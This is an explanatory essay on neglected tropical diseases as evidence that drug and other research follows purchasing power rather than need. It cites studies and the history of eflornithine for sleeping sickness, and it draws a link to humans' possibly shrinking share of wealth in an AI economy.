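# Neglected diseases as evidence that markets serve purchasing power, and what they predict for humans with a shrinking share of wealth

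## How a market decides which illnesses get a drug

A neglected disease is one that mainly affects poor people and attracts little commercial research because its patients cannot pay much. Sleeping sickness, river blindness and Chagas disease are standard examples, and many accounts add malaria and tuberculosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a narrower list of "neglected tropical diseases", which excludes malaria and tuberculosis but still covers at least 21 conditions. These conditions affect about a billion people, according to WHO's *Brief outline*, and some 1.4 billion people needed treatment or prevention for at least one of them at the end of 2024.

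Diseases of the poor are a good test of whether firms choose what to develop by the number of people who need a product or by purchasing power, meaning the money those people can spend, because nobody doubts that the need is real. The question has recently become relevant to AI, which may leave humans with a smaller share of the world's wealth. Humans may then become the poorer party in markets that now serve them, and the way markets have treated poor patients is one of the few precedents for what would follow.

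### Three types of disease

The usual classification comes from the Commission on Macroeconomics and Health, a panel that the WHO convened and the economist Jeffrey Sachs chaired. In its report, Sachs (2001), the commission sorted diseases by where their patients live:

- Type I diseases strike large numbers of people in rich and poor countries alike. Measles, hepatitis B and diabetes are examples. Rich-country buyers give firms a reason to develop products, and the difficulty for poor countries is affording them.
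- Type II diseases occur in both, with a substantial proportion of cases in poor countries. HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis had more than 90% of their cases there. Some research takes place, though less than the harm would warrant.
- Type III diseases occur overwhelmingly or only in poor countries. Sleeping sickness and river blindness are examples, and commercial research on them is close to nil.

The commission noted that people often call Type II diseases "neglected" and Type III diseases "very neglected". It also described as a robust finding that research falls relative to harm from Type I to Type III. Later statistical work has tested this claim.

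The definitions contain no numbers, so WHO's secretariat tried to supply some in *Defining Disease Types I, II and III* (2012). It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years of life lost to early death to the healthy years lost to illness. For each disease, it divided the DALYs per 100,000 people in low- and middle-income countries by the same figure for high-income countries. A ratio under 3 made a disease Type I, 3 to 35 made it Type II, and anything higher made it Type III.

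| Disease | Commission's type (2001) | Burden ratio | Type by ratio (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 0.8 | I |
| Hepatitis B | I | 4.6 | II |
| HIV/AIDS | II, shading into I | 17 | II |
| Tuberculosis | II | 32 | II |
| River blindness | III | 152 | III |
| Malaria | between II and III | 185 | III |
| Measles | I | 267 | III |
| Sleeping sickness | III | 867 | III |

The commission put measles in Type I because the virus can infect children anywhere, but its burden falls mostly on the poor, since rich countries vaccinate almost everybody and many poor children go without. Tetanus and diphtheria, which also have old and cheap vaccines, show the same pattern. A disease can therefore be concentrated among the poor because nobody developed a product or because an existing product never reached them. Only the first case is evidence about what firms choose to develop. The secretariat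 acknowledged that its cut-offs were a suggestion and that a single disease can fall on both sides of them. For example, drugs existed for adults with HIV, but formulations for infants with HIV, most of whom lived in low-income countries, had no commercial market.

### Need and effective demand

Everybody with sleeping sickness needs a cure, but economists count a need as "effective demand" only when it is backed by money. Adam Smith drew this distinction in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He observed that a very poor man might like to have a coach and six horses, but his wish will never bring a coach to market. Smith's "effectual demand" comes only from people willing to pay the rent, wages and ordinary profit needed to supply a good.

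The distinction applies to survival as well as to luxuries such as a coach. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) discusses a dispute over whether US agencies should put the same money value on every life. Critics of the uniform value stress that poor people are willing to pay less than rich people to reduce a risk of death. A family that spends most of its income on food has little left for anything else, so its lower willingness to pay doesn't show that it minds dying less.

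Insurers, governments and donors buy medicines as well as patients, so a pensioner with no savings can have considerable effective demand in a country whose government pays for drugs. The WTO's *Overcoming market failure* (2013) traces the neglect of diseases in poor countries to the limited purchasing power of both governments and patients. It adds that these diseases get no spillover from richer markets. Spillover occurs when a product made for paying customers also benefits people who did not pay for it.

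A coach-builder can make a single coach for one rich customer, but a drug developer spends nearly all the money before selling the first pill. The effective demand for a drug that does not yet exist is therefore the sum of demand from all its future patients, and that sum has to be large enough to cover the cost of development.

### The development rule

The US Congressional Budget Office, in *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), lists what enters a company's forecast: the prices it expects in different countries, the volume it expects to sell at those prices, the likelihood that the project will succeed, and the cost. Put as simply as possible, a firm goes ahead if

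patients × margin per patient × chance of success > fixed cost of development

The margin is the price minus the cost of making and delivering the treatment. The fixed cost of development is what a firm spends before it sells the first unit, including spending on failed attempts.

It is easy to count failures twice. Only about 12% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win US approval. For a single project, the chance of success on the left side of the rule accounts for the risk of failure, and the right side is that project's own budget. The alternative is to drop the chance of success and add the cost of failures to the cost of each success. The Congressional Budget Office's range for the average cost of a new drug, from less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion, already includes failures, along with the cost of tying up capital for a decade or more.

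In an invented example, two projects each cost $150 million and have a 12% chance of success. That works out to $1.25 billion per successful drug, which is within the official range.

| Invented example | Disease of the poor | Disease of the rich |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Margin per patient | $5 | $100,000 |
| Total margin if the drug succeeds | $50 million | $2 billion |
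| Multiplied by a 12% chance | $6 million | $240 million |
| Cost of the project | $150 million | $150 million |
| Does the firm go ahead? | No | Yes |

The disease of the poor has 500 times as many patients as the other disease but offers a fortieth of the money. A drug for it would break even only at a margin of $125 per patient. How badly each disease hurts and how often it kills affect the calculation only by changing what people will pay. The number of patients does matter, because if both groups could pay the same margin, a drug for the more common disease would easily earn more.

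The rule compares the absolute amount of money behind a need with a fixed cost, so other people's wealth does not enter it directly. The ten million would fail the test even if the rich patients did not exist, and they would pass it if each could spare $125 and the fixed cost stayed the same, however rich other people became. Shares of wealth can matter indirectly. If richer customers bid up the pay of chemists and trial staff, the fixed cost rises, and a group whose own money has not changed can drop below the line. Any prediction for humans in an economy full of AI therefore has to distinguish their share of wealth from the amount they have, since the share can shrink while the amount grows.

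### What a competitive market maximises

The development rule concerns one firm and one drug. A more general result from welfare economics supports the slogan that markets serve purchasing power. Takashi Negishi proved this result in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960).

Imagine an economy in which everybody takes prices as given. People spend their income on the goods they like best, firms choose the most profitable output, and supply matches demand. Economists call this state a competitive equilibrium. Negishi showed that it coincides with the answer to a different problem: given the available resources and technology, maximise

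α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where U is each person's utility (satisfaction, expressed as a number) and α is the weight on that person. The weights that make the two coincide are the inverse of each person's marginal utility of income, which is the extra satisfaction that one more dollar would bring them.

A consumer who spends sensibly buys each good until the extra utility from one more unit equals λ times the price, where λ is that person's marginal utility of income. Someone maximising the weighted sum would distribute each good until α times its extra utility was the same for everyone who gets some, and that common value serves as the price. Both conditions hold exactly when α = 1/λ.

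An extra dollar matters a lot to a poor person, so a poor person has a high λ and a low weight. How low depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. The common textbook assumption is logarithmic utility, U = ln W, where W is what a person can spend over a lifetime. Marginal utility is then 1/W, and the weight is W. Someone with 100 times as much to spend gets 100 times the weight, as the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong points out in *Why Do Economists Ignore þe Greatest of All Market Failures?* If marginal utility instead falls with the square of wealth, the factor is 10,000. On that assumption, DeLong's earlier *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003) put Bill Gates's weight at 16 trillion times that of an average Bengali peasant.

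The mechanism is less sinister than these figures make it sound. Nobody sets the weights, and Negishi introduced them to prove that an equilibrium exists. The figures restate in terms of welfare the familiar fact that a dollar buys the same whoever holds it. They also assume, though the theorem does not, that one utility curve measures everybody's well-being on the same scale. Citing the figures does not endorse the weights. Some models in climate economics use Negishi weights, and Elizabeth Stanton objects that this freezes the present distribution of income between regions (abstract reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, 2016).

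A more serious difficulty is that drugs violate the theorem's assumptions. Negishi assumed perfect competition and non-increasing returns, meaning that doubling a firm's inputs never more than doubles its output. A drug with a billion-dollar fixed cost and pills that cost pennies to make has increasing returns, and a patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly. The theorem therefore proves nothing about drug development, but it is useful as a baseline. Where its assumptions hold and people have similar tastes, a person with a hundredth of the money gets roughly a hundredth of the goods, because goods like bread and cloth can be sold in small amounts. A large fixed cost creates a threshold, and a group whose spending would fall short of it gets no drug at all.

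### Poverty and market failure

Economists usually call an outcome a market failure only if some change could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour uses this strict definition in *The other DeLong quibble* (2010), which argues that some people's poverty may be unfair, and redistribution can address it, but an economy can be perfectly efficient with poor people in it. DeLong would count unequal wealth as the greatest market failure, because the weighted sum of utilities that the market maximises is so far from the unweighted sum. Both accept the same account of how the market works but judge it by different standards. The argument from neglected diseases does not depend on which standard is right, but it does depend on how much of the neglect comes from the patients' poverty and how much from defects that would hold back research even if the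 patients had money.

In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2001), the economist Michael Kremer separates poverty from the other causes of underinvestment in vaccine research. If poverty were the only cause, he reasons, there would be no particular case for spending aid on vaccines rather than food or shelter. But vaccine research has other problems. Rivals can often design around a vaccine patent. Governments are the main buyers, and they also regulate vaccines and rule on patent rights. Once a firm has spent money on research, governments are tempted to force the price down to the cost of manufacture. Firms expect this and invest less. And because a malaria vaccine would benefit many small countries, each can hope the others will pay for the research.

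Sachs describes a property of knowledge that underlies these problems. One person's use of knowledge does not leave less of it for others, so a discovery that anyone may copy earns its discoverer little. Rich countries respond by publicly funding basic science and granting patents on finished products. Both remedies fail for the diseases of poor countries, because the governments cannot afford the science and a patent on a product without a market is worth very little.

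Kremer estimates that a hypothetical single-dose malaria vaccine that was 80% effective would reach 42.1 million people a year and save 17.6 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The World Bank's standard for a "highly cost effective" measure in a poor country was $100 per DALY, and by that standard the vaccine would be worth buying at $41 per person. Past prices suggested that its developer would probably get no more than $2. Kremer attributes this roughly twentyfold gap to defects in the market.

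But the $100 is itself a poor country's figure. Kremer notes that American analysts accept $50,000 to $100,000 for a year of life. At $50,000, the vaccine would be worth about $21,000 per person by the same calculation. So the drop from $21,000 to $41, a factor of about 500, reflects differences in wealth, and the drop from $41 to $2 reflects market failure. This split is crude, because a threshold for health planners doesn't measure what ministries or parents in malarial countries would pay, and some of the second drop may also reflect poverty. Still, it suggests that poverty explains most of the gap. So does the fact that rich patients' diseases attract drugs despite similar market defects, such as the European price controls Kremer cites, which held medicines to about half the American level.

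A subsidy can change the firm's calculation in two ways. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research inputs whether or not a product results. Pull funding promises money or another reward for a result, such as a guaranteed purchase of a finished vaccine. In the invented example, the disease of the poor was $144 million short. A donor could close the gap with an upfront grant of $144 million or a promise of $1.2 billion on success, since a 12% chance of $1.2 billion is worth $144 million (leaving interest aside). If the project fails, the donor loses the grant money, whereas under a promise the firm bears the loss. The firm must also trust the donor to keep that promise years later.

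### The argument in premises

Demand-weighted selection is the process by which products, firms or AI agents survive and spread according to the money spent on them. The argument from neglected diseases treats the drug market as a case of it and then extends the lesson to humans:

1. A new medicine has a large fixed cost of development, and a commercial firm will bear that cost only if it expects buyers to repay it.
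2. What buyers can repay depends on their purchasing power, and on that of anyone who pays on their behalf, as well as on how many they are.
3. Commercial research has in fact neglected diseases that harm very many poor people, and lack of purchasing power explains more of the neglect than scientific difficulty or market failure does.
4. Poor patients have obtained new medicines mainly where somebody richer paid for the development or needed the same product.
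5. Medicines are not a special case: demand-weighted selection works in the same way on other products with large fixed costs.
6. AI may leave humans with so small a share of wealth that they cannot cover the cost of developing what they need, or cannot match the bids of richer buyers for what is scarce.
7. In that event markets would neglect human needs, however many humans had them, except where somebody richer paid or wanted the same things.

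## Tests of whether need or money directs research

Most discussions of neglect start from a count of new drugs. In the best-known count, *Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller et al., 2002) found that 16 of the 1,393 new chemical entities marketed between 1975 and 1999, or 1.1%, were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active molecule no regulator has approved before, so the count leaves out new uses and formulations of old drugs.

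Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, covered the next twelve years with a longer list of 49 diseases. Of 850 new products of all kinds, 37 (4%) were for diseases on the list, and 25 of those were new formulations, combinations or uses of existing drugs. Only four of the 336 new chemical entities were for neglected diseases: three for malaria and one for diarrhoeal disease. Pedrique and colleagues also give the burden of each group of diseases in DALYs. Dividing one by the other gives a rate:

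| Disease group | New chemical entities, 2000–2011 | Burden in 2004 (million DALYs) | New chemical entities per 100 million DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 81 | 80 | 102 |
| Diabetes | 9 | 20 | 46 |
| Neuropsychiatric disorders | 49 | 199 | 25 |
| HIV/AIDS | 12 | 59 | 21 |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 29 | 151 | 19 |
| Other infectious and parasitic diseases | 23 | 181 | 13 |
| Neglected diseases | 4 | 160 | 2.5 |

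For the same disease burden, cancer got about 40 times as many new molecules as neglected diseases. Cancer is an outlier, however, and heart disease got about eight times as many. The bottom row has only four drugs, so one more approval would have raised its rate by a quarter.

The older figure is well known but less reliable than it seems. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the 1975–1999 count by the same method and found 32 drugs, twice as many. Five of the original 16 had not won approval in those years. The corrected share would be about 2.3%, which is still very low. Using a broader definition of neglected disease, they counted 46 products. Private companies had sponsored 38 of these, so there was some commercial research on these diseases.

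The Brazilian researchers Leonardo Ferreira and Adriano Andricopulo counted 256 new drugs from January 2012 to September 2018, of which eight (3.1%) were for neglected diseases (Julião, 2019, *Neglected diseases continue to require attention despite progress*). Two of the eight, bedaquiline for tuberculosis and tafenoquine for malaria, were new chemical entities.

The newest count, in Policy Cures Research's *Infectious Disease R&D Tracker* (2025), lists 979 approved products for neglected diseases since 1999, far more than the 183 that an earlier page from the same organization gave for 1999 to 2023. But 812 of the 979 are diagnostic tests, including 274 for dengue alone, and the compilers now list individually many tests that they used to group together. The other 167 are drugs, vaccines, insecticides and other products. The tracker has no matching total for other diseases, so its count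 can't be converted into a percentage and compared with the older percentages.

### What a count cannot prove

Some of the neglect in these counts results from how they define neglected diseases. The tracker includes a disease only if the commercial market is too small to attract private research, and it excludes any type of product that has a viable market. A disease of the poor that attracted many commercial drugs would therefore never appear in it. Pedrique and colleagues left out HIV/AIDS because it is not confined to poor countries. Including it would raise the neglected diseases' share of new chemical entities from 1% to nearly 5%.

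Trends over time are also hard to interpret, because a field can evidently decline for reasons other than its patients' poverty. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024) tracks the industry's work from 1953 to 2022 using the official names that developers request for new substances, usually when clinical trials begin. Names for drugs against infections and parasites became much rarer, but so did names for heart drugs and drugs acting on the brain, which rich patients buy in quantity. In the last decade, 56% of new names went to drugs for cancer and the immune system.

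Even a perfect count of new drugs would show only that diseases of the poor get few of them. These diseases differ from those of the rich in more than money. Parasites cause many of them, patents are weaker where the patients live, and some already have a cheap old cure. To show that money directs research, a study has to compare diseases or periods that differ in money and as little else as possible.

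### Sickness in rich and poor countries

Lichtenberg (2005), in *Pharmaceutical innovation and the burden of disease in developing and developed countries*, asked how much a year of healthy life lost in a poor country counts, compared with one lost in a rich country, in deciding which drugs exist. He fitted this equation across diseases:

T = A × (D + θ₁L + θ₂H)^β

T is the number of drugs for a disease and A is a constant. D, L and H are the DALYs lost to the disease in developed countries, in developing countries with low mortality, and in developing countries with high mortality. If need alone directed research, a DALY would count the same everywhere and both θs would equal 1. If only the needs of rich countries counted, both would equal 0. The exponent β is an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of drugs associated with a 1% change in burden.

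Lichtenberg matched 554 drugs on sale in the United States to 59 diseases. A disease with a 10% higher burden in developed countries had about 2.1% more drugs, while its burden elsewhere made no detectable difference to the number. The result held when he counted only the drugs that US regulators had classed as significant improvements on existing treatments.

Lichtenberg's first test counted drugs sold in America, where a company has little reason to launch a treatment for sleeping sickness. He repeated the test with drugs launched in about 50 countries between 1982 and 2002, and again could not distinguish the weights on poor countries from zero. The second dataset covers only 26 classes of drug and records only four new antimalarials, although 14 malaria drugs were on the US market. Failing to detect an effect in 26 noisy observations is weak evidence that there is none. The two tests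 are more convincing together because they agree despite having different faults.

### Patients' income and public funders

A region is a rough proxy for wealth. In *Patient income and health innovation*, Moradpour and Hollis (2020) used income itself, relating the number of clinical trials in each disease area to the health losses the disease causes and the average income of the people who have it. Average income strongly predicted the number of trials. They could also identify the diseases that receive too little research for the harm they do, and calculate how much extra funding would bring them up to the present average.

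Income predicted trials whether or not industry paid for them. The development rule implies this for company trials, but government agencies and charities have no sales to forecast, so one might expect them to fill the gap that companies leave. The sums are large enough to matter. *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) puts US companies' research spending at nearly $100 billion a year and that of the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder, at around $50 billion.

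Several things could explain why public money follows patients' income. The governments that can afford trials are mostly rich, and they spend their taxpayers' money on illnesses their taxpayers get, so purchasing power acts through budgets instead of sales. Academic doctors also recruit patients from their own hospitals and often test drugs that a company has already developed, so gaps in commercial research carry over into public research. The correlation does not show which reason matters most. Whichever it is, public funding now adds to the tilt towards richer patients, and a donor who wants to offset the market has to direct money deliberately towards poorer patients' diseases.

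Donors do not always aim at the largest need either. *Current Pipelines for Neglected Diseases* (di Procolo and Jommi, 2014) examined 650 clinical studies and concluded that the risk of a disease spreading seemed to be the most important influence on which diseases researchers chose. The role of prevalence and unmet need was unclear. Funders may favor fast-spreading diseases because they worry about infections that could reach them, but such diseases are also good targets for anyone who wants to prevent the most harm.

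Some of the correlation Moradpour and Hollis found between low income and few trials must come from the success of earlier research. When vaccination has left a disease such as measles mainly among the poor, it can have few trials because an effective vaccine already exists. Comparing diseases at a single point in time cannot remove this effect.

### How strongly research follows the market

Anybody who tries to measure the effect of market size on research meets the problem that a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around it with demography. They first set out a model in which research effort on a disease is

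mY − r/δ, or zero if that is negative

Y is the combined income of everyone with the disease, m is the profit a seller makes per dollar of that income, r is the interest rate, and δ measures how readily research spending yields a new drug. Ten million patients with incomes of $500 and 100,000 patients with incomes of $50,000 have the same Y, $5 billion, so they would attract the same amount of research. A disease attracts no research if Y is below a certain threshold. Harder science (a lower δ) raises that threshold, so a disease with no research might have poor patients, difficult biology or both.

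Acemoglu and Linn measured how heavily each age group uses each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the market for each category changed as the US population aged. When a large generation reaches its fifties, the market for drugs that people take in their fifties grows for reasons unrelated to scientific advances. A market that was 1% larger had 4 to 6% more newly approved drugs. Approvals responded most to current market size and to market size five to ten years ahead, which suggests that companies were anticipating changes in demand. Patents showed no statistically significant response, perhaps because they are hard to match to drug categories.

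These estimates include generics (copies of existing drugs), which responded more strongly than original products. The version that Acemoglu and Linn (2004) published a year later focuses on non-generic drugs and new molecules, and still reports a large effect.

The result is about as consistent with need directing research as with money directing it, because ageing both makes more people ill and gives companies more customers. Distinguishing the two explanations requires Lichtenberg's finding that extra illness in poor countries brings no extra drugs.

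Acemoglu and Linn describe a cleaner test by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who studied three US policies that made certain vaccines more profitable without increasing the need for them. In 1986 a new fund insured manufacturers of several childhood vaccines against lawsuits. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, began to pay for flu shots. After these changes, companies started significantly more trials of new vaccines against the diseases concerned. Of the results here, this comes closest to isolating the effect of money, although it covers six diseases in a rich country.

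Later estimates of the response are much lower. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) used newer data, counted new chemical entities, and found an elasticity of 0.23. This means a market 10% larger gets 2.3% more new drugs, where Acemoglu and Linn's working paper would imply 40 to 60% more. On average, one more drug required $2.5 billion in additional revenue. Dubois and colleagues argue that this figure is plausible because making and distributing drugs takes about half of revenue and accounting studies put the cost of developing one at $800 million to $1 billion.

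The lower figure is the better guide to neglected diseases because the higher one partly reflects generics, which cannot help when a disease has no drug to copy. An elasticity of 4 also cannot hold over a wide range of market sizes. If a market doubled, the number of drugs would rise sixteenfold, and each would earn an eighth of what drugs earned before. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), a literature review from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health-policy institute, concludes that how strongly innovation responds probably varies with the time allowed, the size of the price change and the number of patients.

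Dubois and colleagues' average elasticity of 0.23 poses a problem for the view that money alone directs research. Taken literally, it means that a disease with a hundredth of the usual market would still get about a third of the usual number of drugs, yet many neglected diseases get none. One possibility is that the number of drugs falls slowly with market size among diseases with profitable markets, then drops sharply near the point where a project can no longer cover its fixed cost. The average would then be a poor guide to the poorest markets. The other possibility is that something besides market size limits research.

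### Weak patents

Lichtenberg offers arithmetic that makes poverty look less decisive. Suppose the first pill of a new drug costs $800 million to produce and every later one costs $1. With a billion customers each buying one pill, a company would break even at $1.80 a pill. A very large number of poor people could therefore cover a drug's costs, if the seller could keep the price above the cost of manufacture. Where patents are weak, rival manufacturers copy the drug and push the price down to $1. On this view, stronger patents are the remedy for neglect.

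The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, required member countries to adopt minimum levels of patent protection, and they did so at different times. Kyle and McGahan (2012) used these differences in timing, along with differences in how severely each disease affects each country, to test whether companies did more research on a country's diseases after it strengthened patents. They did for diseases common in rich countries, but research on the most prevalent diseases in developing countries did not increase when those countries strengthened their patents.

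The null result is not conclusive, because drugs take a decade or more to develop, many poor countries adopted the laws late, and companies may have expected weak enforcement. But the contrast with rich countries fits Sachs's point that a patent is worth very little without a market. Lichtenberg's billion customers are also hypothetical, since the billion or so people with neglected tropical diseases have many different diseases, each of which needs its own drugs. Weak patents may well matter in middle-income countries with money to spend, but they don't explain neglect well in general.

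### Harder science

Some neglected diseases are scientifically difficult, and funding research on them has not always produced new products. Cohen and colleagues note that tuberculosis had received about as much research money as malaria, yet between 2000 and May 2009 malaria gained 11 new products and tuberculosis none. Of the money for HIV products designed for developing countries in 2007, 64% went to vaccines and 18% to microbicides (gels and similar products that block infection), but regulators had approved no product of either kind by the time of the study.

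If difficulty were the main cause of neglect, there should be a long record of failed attempts, but Pedrique and colleagues found few attempts of any kind. Of 148,445 clinical trials in two large registries, 2,016 were for neglected diseases, a little over 1%. For 13 of the 49 diseases they studied, including Buruli ulcer, a bacterial infection that destroys skin, nobody was running a trial even though patients lacked adequate treatment or prevention. Companies have kept running trials for Alzheimer's disease and cancer despite the risk of failure, so that risk seems unlikely to explain why neglected diseases have so few.

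Lichtenberg's third test compares diseases that are scientifically more alike. For 25 kinds of cancer, he related the number of new cases in more and less developed countries to the number of medical journal articles. Articles on drug treatment increased with cases in the more developed countries but not with cases in the less developed ones. Articles on other aspects of these cancers, such as surgery and causes, showed the same pattern, but only about a third as strongly. Intractable biology should slow both kinds of research, so the stronger pattern in drug research suggests that the market influences it. Articles are an imperfect measure of drug development, and some cancers common in poor countries may be difficult to treat with drugs in particular.

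Some medicines for neglected diseases were delayed even though the molecules already existed. Malan and colleagues trace tafenoquine, the malaria drug approved in 2018, to a name proposed in 1998. Moxidectin was named around 1990 as a veterinary drug, and US regulators approved it for river blindness in 2018. Miltefosine began as a cancer drug in the 1980s before doctors used it against visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. The difficulty of the science explains why some well-funded programmes failed, but it explains little of why there were so few programmes.

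### Cures that never reach the patient

Poor countries may mainly need someone to deliver existing medicines. In 2023, 1.495 billion people needed treatment or prevention for a neglected tropical disease, and 867 million received treatment for at least one, according to figures from WHO's *Global report on neglected tropical diseases 2025* reproduced by Human Progress (2025). More than 600 million people went without, and for many of them a new drug would have made no difference.

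Poor delivery cannot explain most of the list, however. Pedrique and colleagues judged that a disease had no crucial research gap if there was a means of prevention or at least two safe, effective treatments usable in the field. Only 11 of the 49 diseases met this standard, including Guinea-worm disease, which people catch from drinking water. For the other 38, treatments are inadequate or don't exist, so better delivery would not be enough. Because this is a count of diseases rather than patients, the share of suffering that existing medicines could relieve may be larger than 11 in 49.

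Failed delivery is also a weak alternative to the explanation that markets serve purchasing power. Cohen and colleagues put lack of resources first among the obstacles to delivery, ahead of weak health systems, patent disputes and local attitudes to medicine. A clinic without the money for staff or transport lacks effective demand, just as a disease without a research budget does. Failed delivery still matters to the argument because it limits what more research could achieve.

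### Crop pests

Medicine is an unusual industry, with strict regulators, public insurers and long patents. If purchasing power directs research generally, the same pattern should appear in other industries. Agriculture is a close parallel because crop diseases and pests differ by region, and breeders spend much of their effort on resistance to particular ones.

The European maize borer and the maize rootworm trouble farmers in the United States and Western Europe. The maize stalk borer lives in sub-Saharan Africa and destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize each year. *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* (2021), Jacob Moscona's article for Harvard University, counts 5,334 biotechnology patents related to the two pests of rich countries and five related to the stalk borer.

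Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, show that the pattern is general. Their data include where the world's crop pests and pathogens are known to occur and which crops each one attacks. For each crop, they calculate how much these threats differ between each pair of countries, and they call this difference mismatch. A seed bred for Iowa should do worse where different insects eat the plant. They attribute 15 to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries to technology designed for conditions elsewhere.

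An earlier version, Moscona and Sastry (2022), found that mismatch cut the transfer of new plant varieties by 30% for the typical crop and pair of countries. A country also grew less of the crops whose local pests differed most from those in the leading research countries. This comparison is between crops within one country, so bad government or poor roads, which would affect all the crops, cannot explain the result. Mismatch with countries that do little research had no such effect.

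During the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, governments and philanthropists paid for breeding programmes in tropical regions. Production then expanded in places whose pests resembled those around the new breeding centres. The funded research produced usable seeds, so the science had not been impossible when it was neglected.

It is less certain that farmers' money drew researchers to rich countries' pests. In Moscona and Sastry's model, researchers work on local threats partly because they know them and have test fields nearby. More than half of private agricultural research takes place in North America, so plant breeders might neglect African insects simply because they are far away, even if African farmers were rich. The effects of distance and money are hard to separate over time, because wealth is a large part of why the laboratories are where they are. The productivity figure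 also depends on a model. The 2022 version compares the real world with a deliberately extreme one in which researchers know as much about every pest as about those of the leading countries.

Not all poor farmers lost out. Moscona's map shows that India and parts of Brazil have much less pest mismatch with the United States than large areas of Africa do. Farmers in those parts of Brazil and in India benefit from spillover, because they happen to fight similar pests and can use technology that American buyers paid for. The farmers who went without were those who were poor and also had different needs from the rich.

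### Supermarket goods

Supermarket products don't need billion-dollar trials, and their makers can serve small groups of customers profitably. Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used barcode-scanner data from US shops to track product innovation between 2004 and 2015. He found that prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, or about 7.5% over eleven years. When he included the value of new varieties, the gap widened to 0.88 points a year.

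In Jaravel's explanation, growth and rising inequality increased spending on the kinds of goods that richer households buy, manufacturers responded by launching more of these products, and the new competition held down the prices of existing ones. Jaravel calculates that this process accounts for over half of the gap. Across everything households buy, including housing and services, the gap was only 0.37 percentage points a year.

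These differences are small compared with those in medicine, since poorer Americans still had well-stocked shops while patients with Buruli ulcer had no trials. The low cost of launching a new yoghurt probably explains much of the contrast. Unlike the drug studies, the retail evidence shows that poorer households could fall behind even if their own spending didn't fall. Faster growth in richer households' spending was enough to draw new products, and the price competition that came with them, towards the rich.

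## Sleeping sickness: a drug dropped, and the push funding that followed

The history of sleeping sickness is unusually well documented, so it can show how a particular disease came to be neglected, which studies comparing many diseases cannot. It includes a company that stopped making a drug that worked. Tsetse flies carry the parasite that causes the disease. In the first stage, the parasite multiplies in the blood and lymph, causing fevers and headaches. In the second, it invades the brain and causes confusion, disturbed sleep, coma and almost always death. The *gambiense* form, found in West and Central Africa, accounts for more than 95% of cases and is the main focus of this section.

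Colonial control campaigns had nearly stopped transmission of sleeping sickness by the early 1960s, according to Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues (2014) in *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*. Neglect and political upheaval then let the disease return, and it reached a new peak in the 1990s. *Sleeping Sickness at the Crossroads* reports some 300,000 suspected cases in 19 countries around 2001.

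### An arsenic compound and a failed cancer drug

From the 1950s, doctors treated second-stage patients with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound. The injections burned patients' veins. In 5 to 10% of patients, the drug set off a brain reaction with convulsions and coma, which killed about half of those affected. That means about 2.5 to 5% of all patients died from the reaction, so the usual figure of one in twenty is at the upper end of the range. By the 1990s, melarsoprol was also failing to cure up to 30% of patients in some areas. Doctors kept using it because the untreated disease kills nearly everybody.

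A safer drug came out of cancer research. Ebikeme (2014), in *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug*, tells how scientists at the drug company Merrell designed eflornithine in the 1970s to block an enzyme that cells need to multiply. It failed as a cancer treatment. Cyrus Bacchi, a biochemist who studied the sleeping sickness parasite, obtained 25 grams from the company and used it to cure infected mice. The physician Simon Van Nieuwenhove then took some to southern Sudan in a suitcase and gave it, diluted in fruit juice, to 20 patients, most of whom recovered. In Brussels, a woman whose doctors considered her terminally ill woke from a coma on the third day of treatment. US regulators approved eflornithine for sleeping sickness in 1990. According to Eperon and colleagues, it cured about 90% of second-stage patients, and fewer than 2% died during treatment.

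The search for cancer drugs had already paid for much of the work, a case of spillover, so the manufacturer did not have to recover the full cost of a new drug from African patients. It only had to decide whether sales to them justified continued production. Hoechst Marion Roussel, the owner by then, stopped making eflornithine in 1995 because the drug was not profitable, according to *Supply of Sleeping Sickness Drugs Secured* (2001), a press release from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The market was too small despite 300,000 suspected cases, 15 times the number of rich patients who justified a new drug in the invented example of the development rule.

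The end of production is better dated to 1995 than to 1999, the year given by both Ebikeme and an MSF field report from Sudan. MSF's press release when production resumed gave 1995 and the company's name at the time, and Eperon and colleagues give the same year and company. MSF also said in May 2001 that it had been working for more than two years to bring abandoned drugs back, which makes a halt in 1999 unlikely. Ebikeme names Sanofi as the company responsible, but Sanofi inherited the drug only later. The 1999 date may refer to when the remaining stock, which the company sold to MSF, ran out.

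Ebikeme reports that the company gave WHO the patent rights so that it could find another manufacturer. WHO and MSF searched for one and failed, even though the drug was approved and effective. Patents were not the obstacle, since an interested firm could have had the rights.

### What brought the drug back

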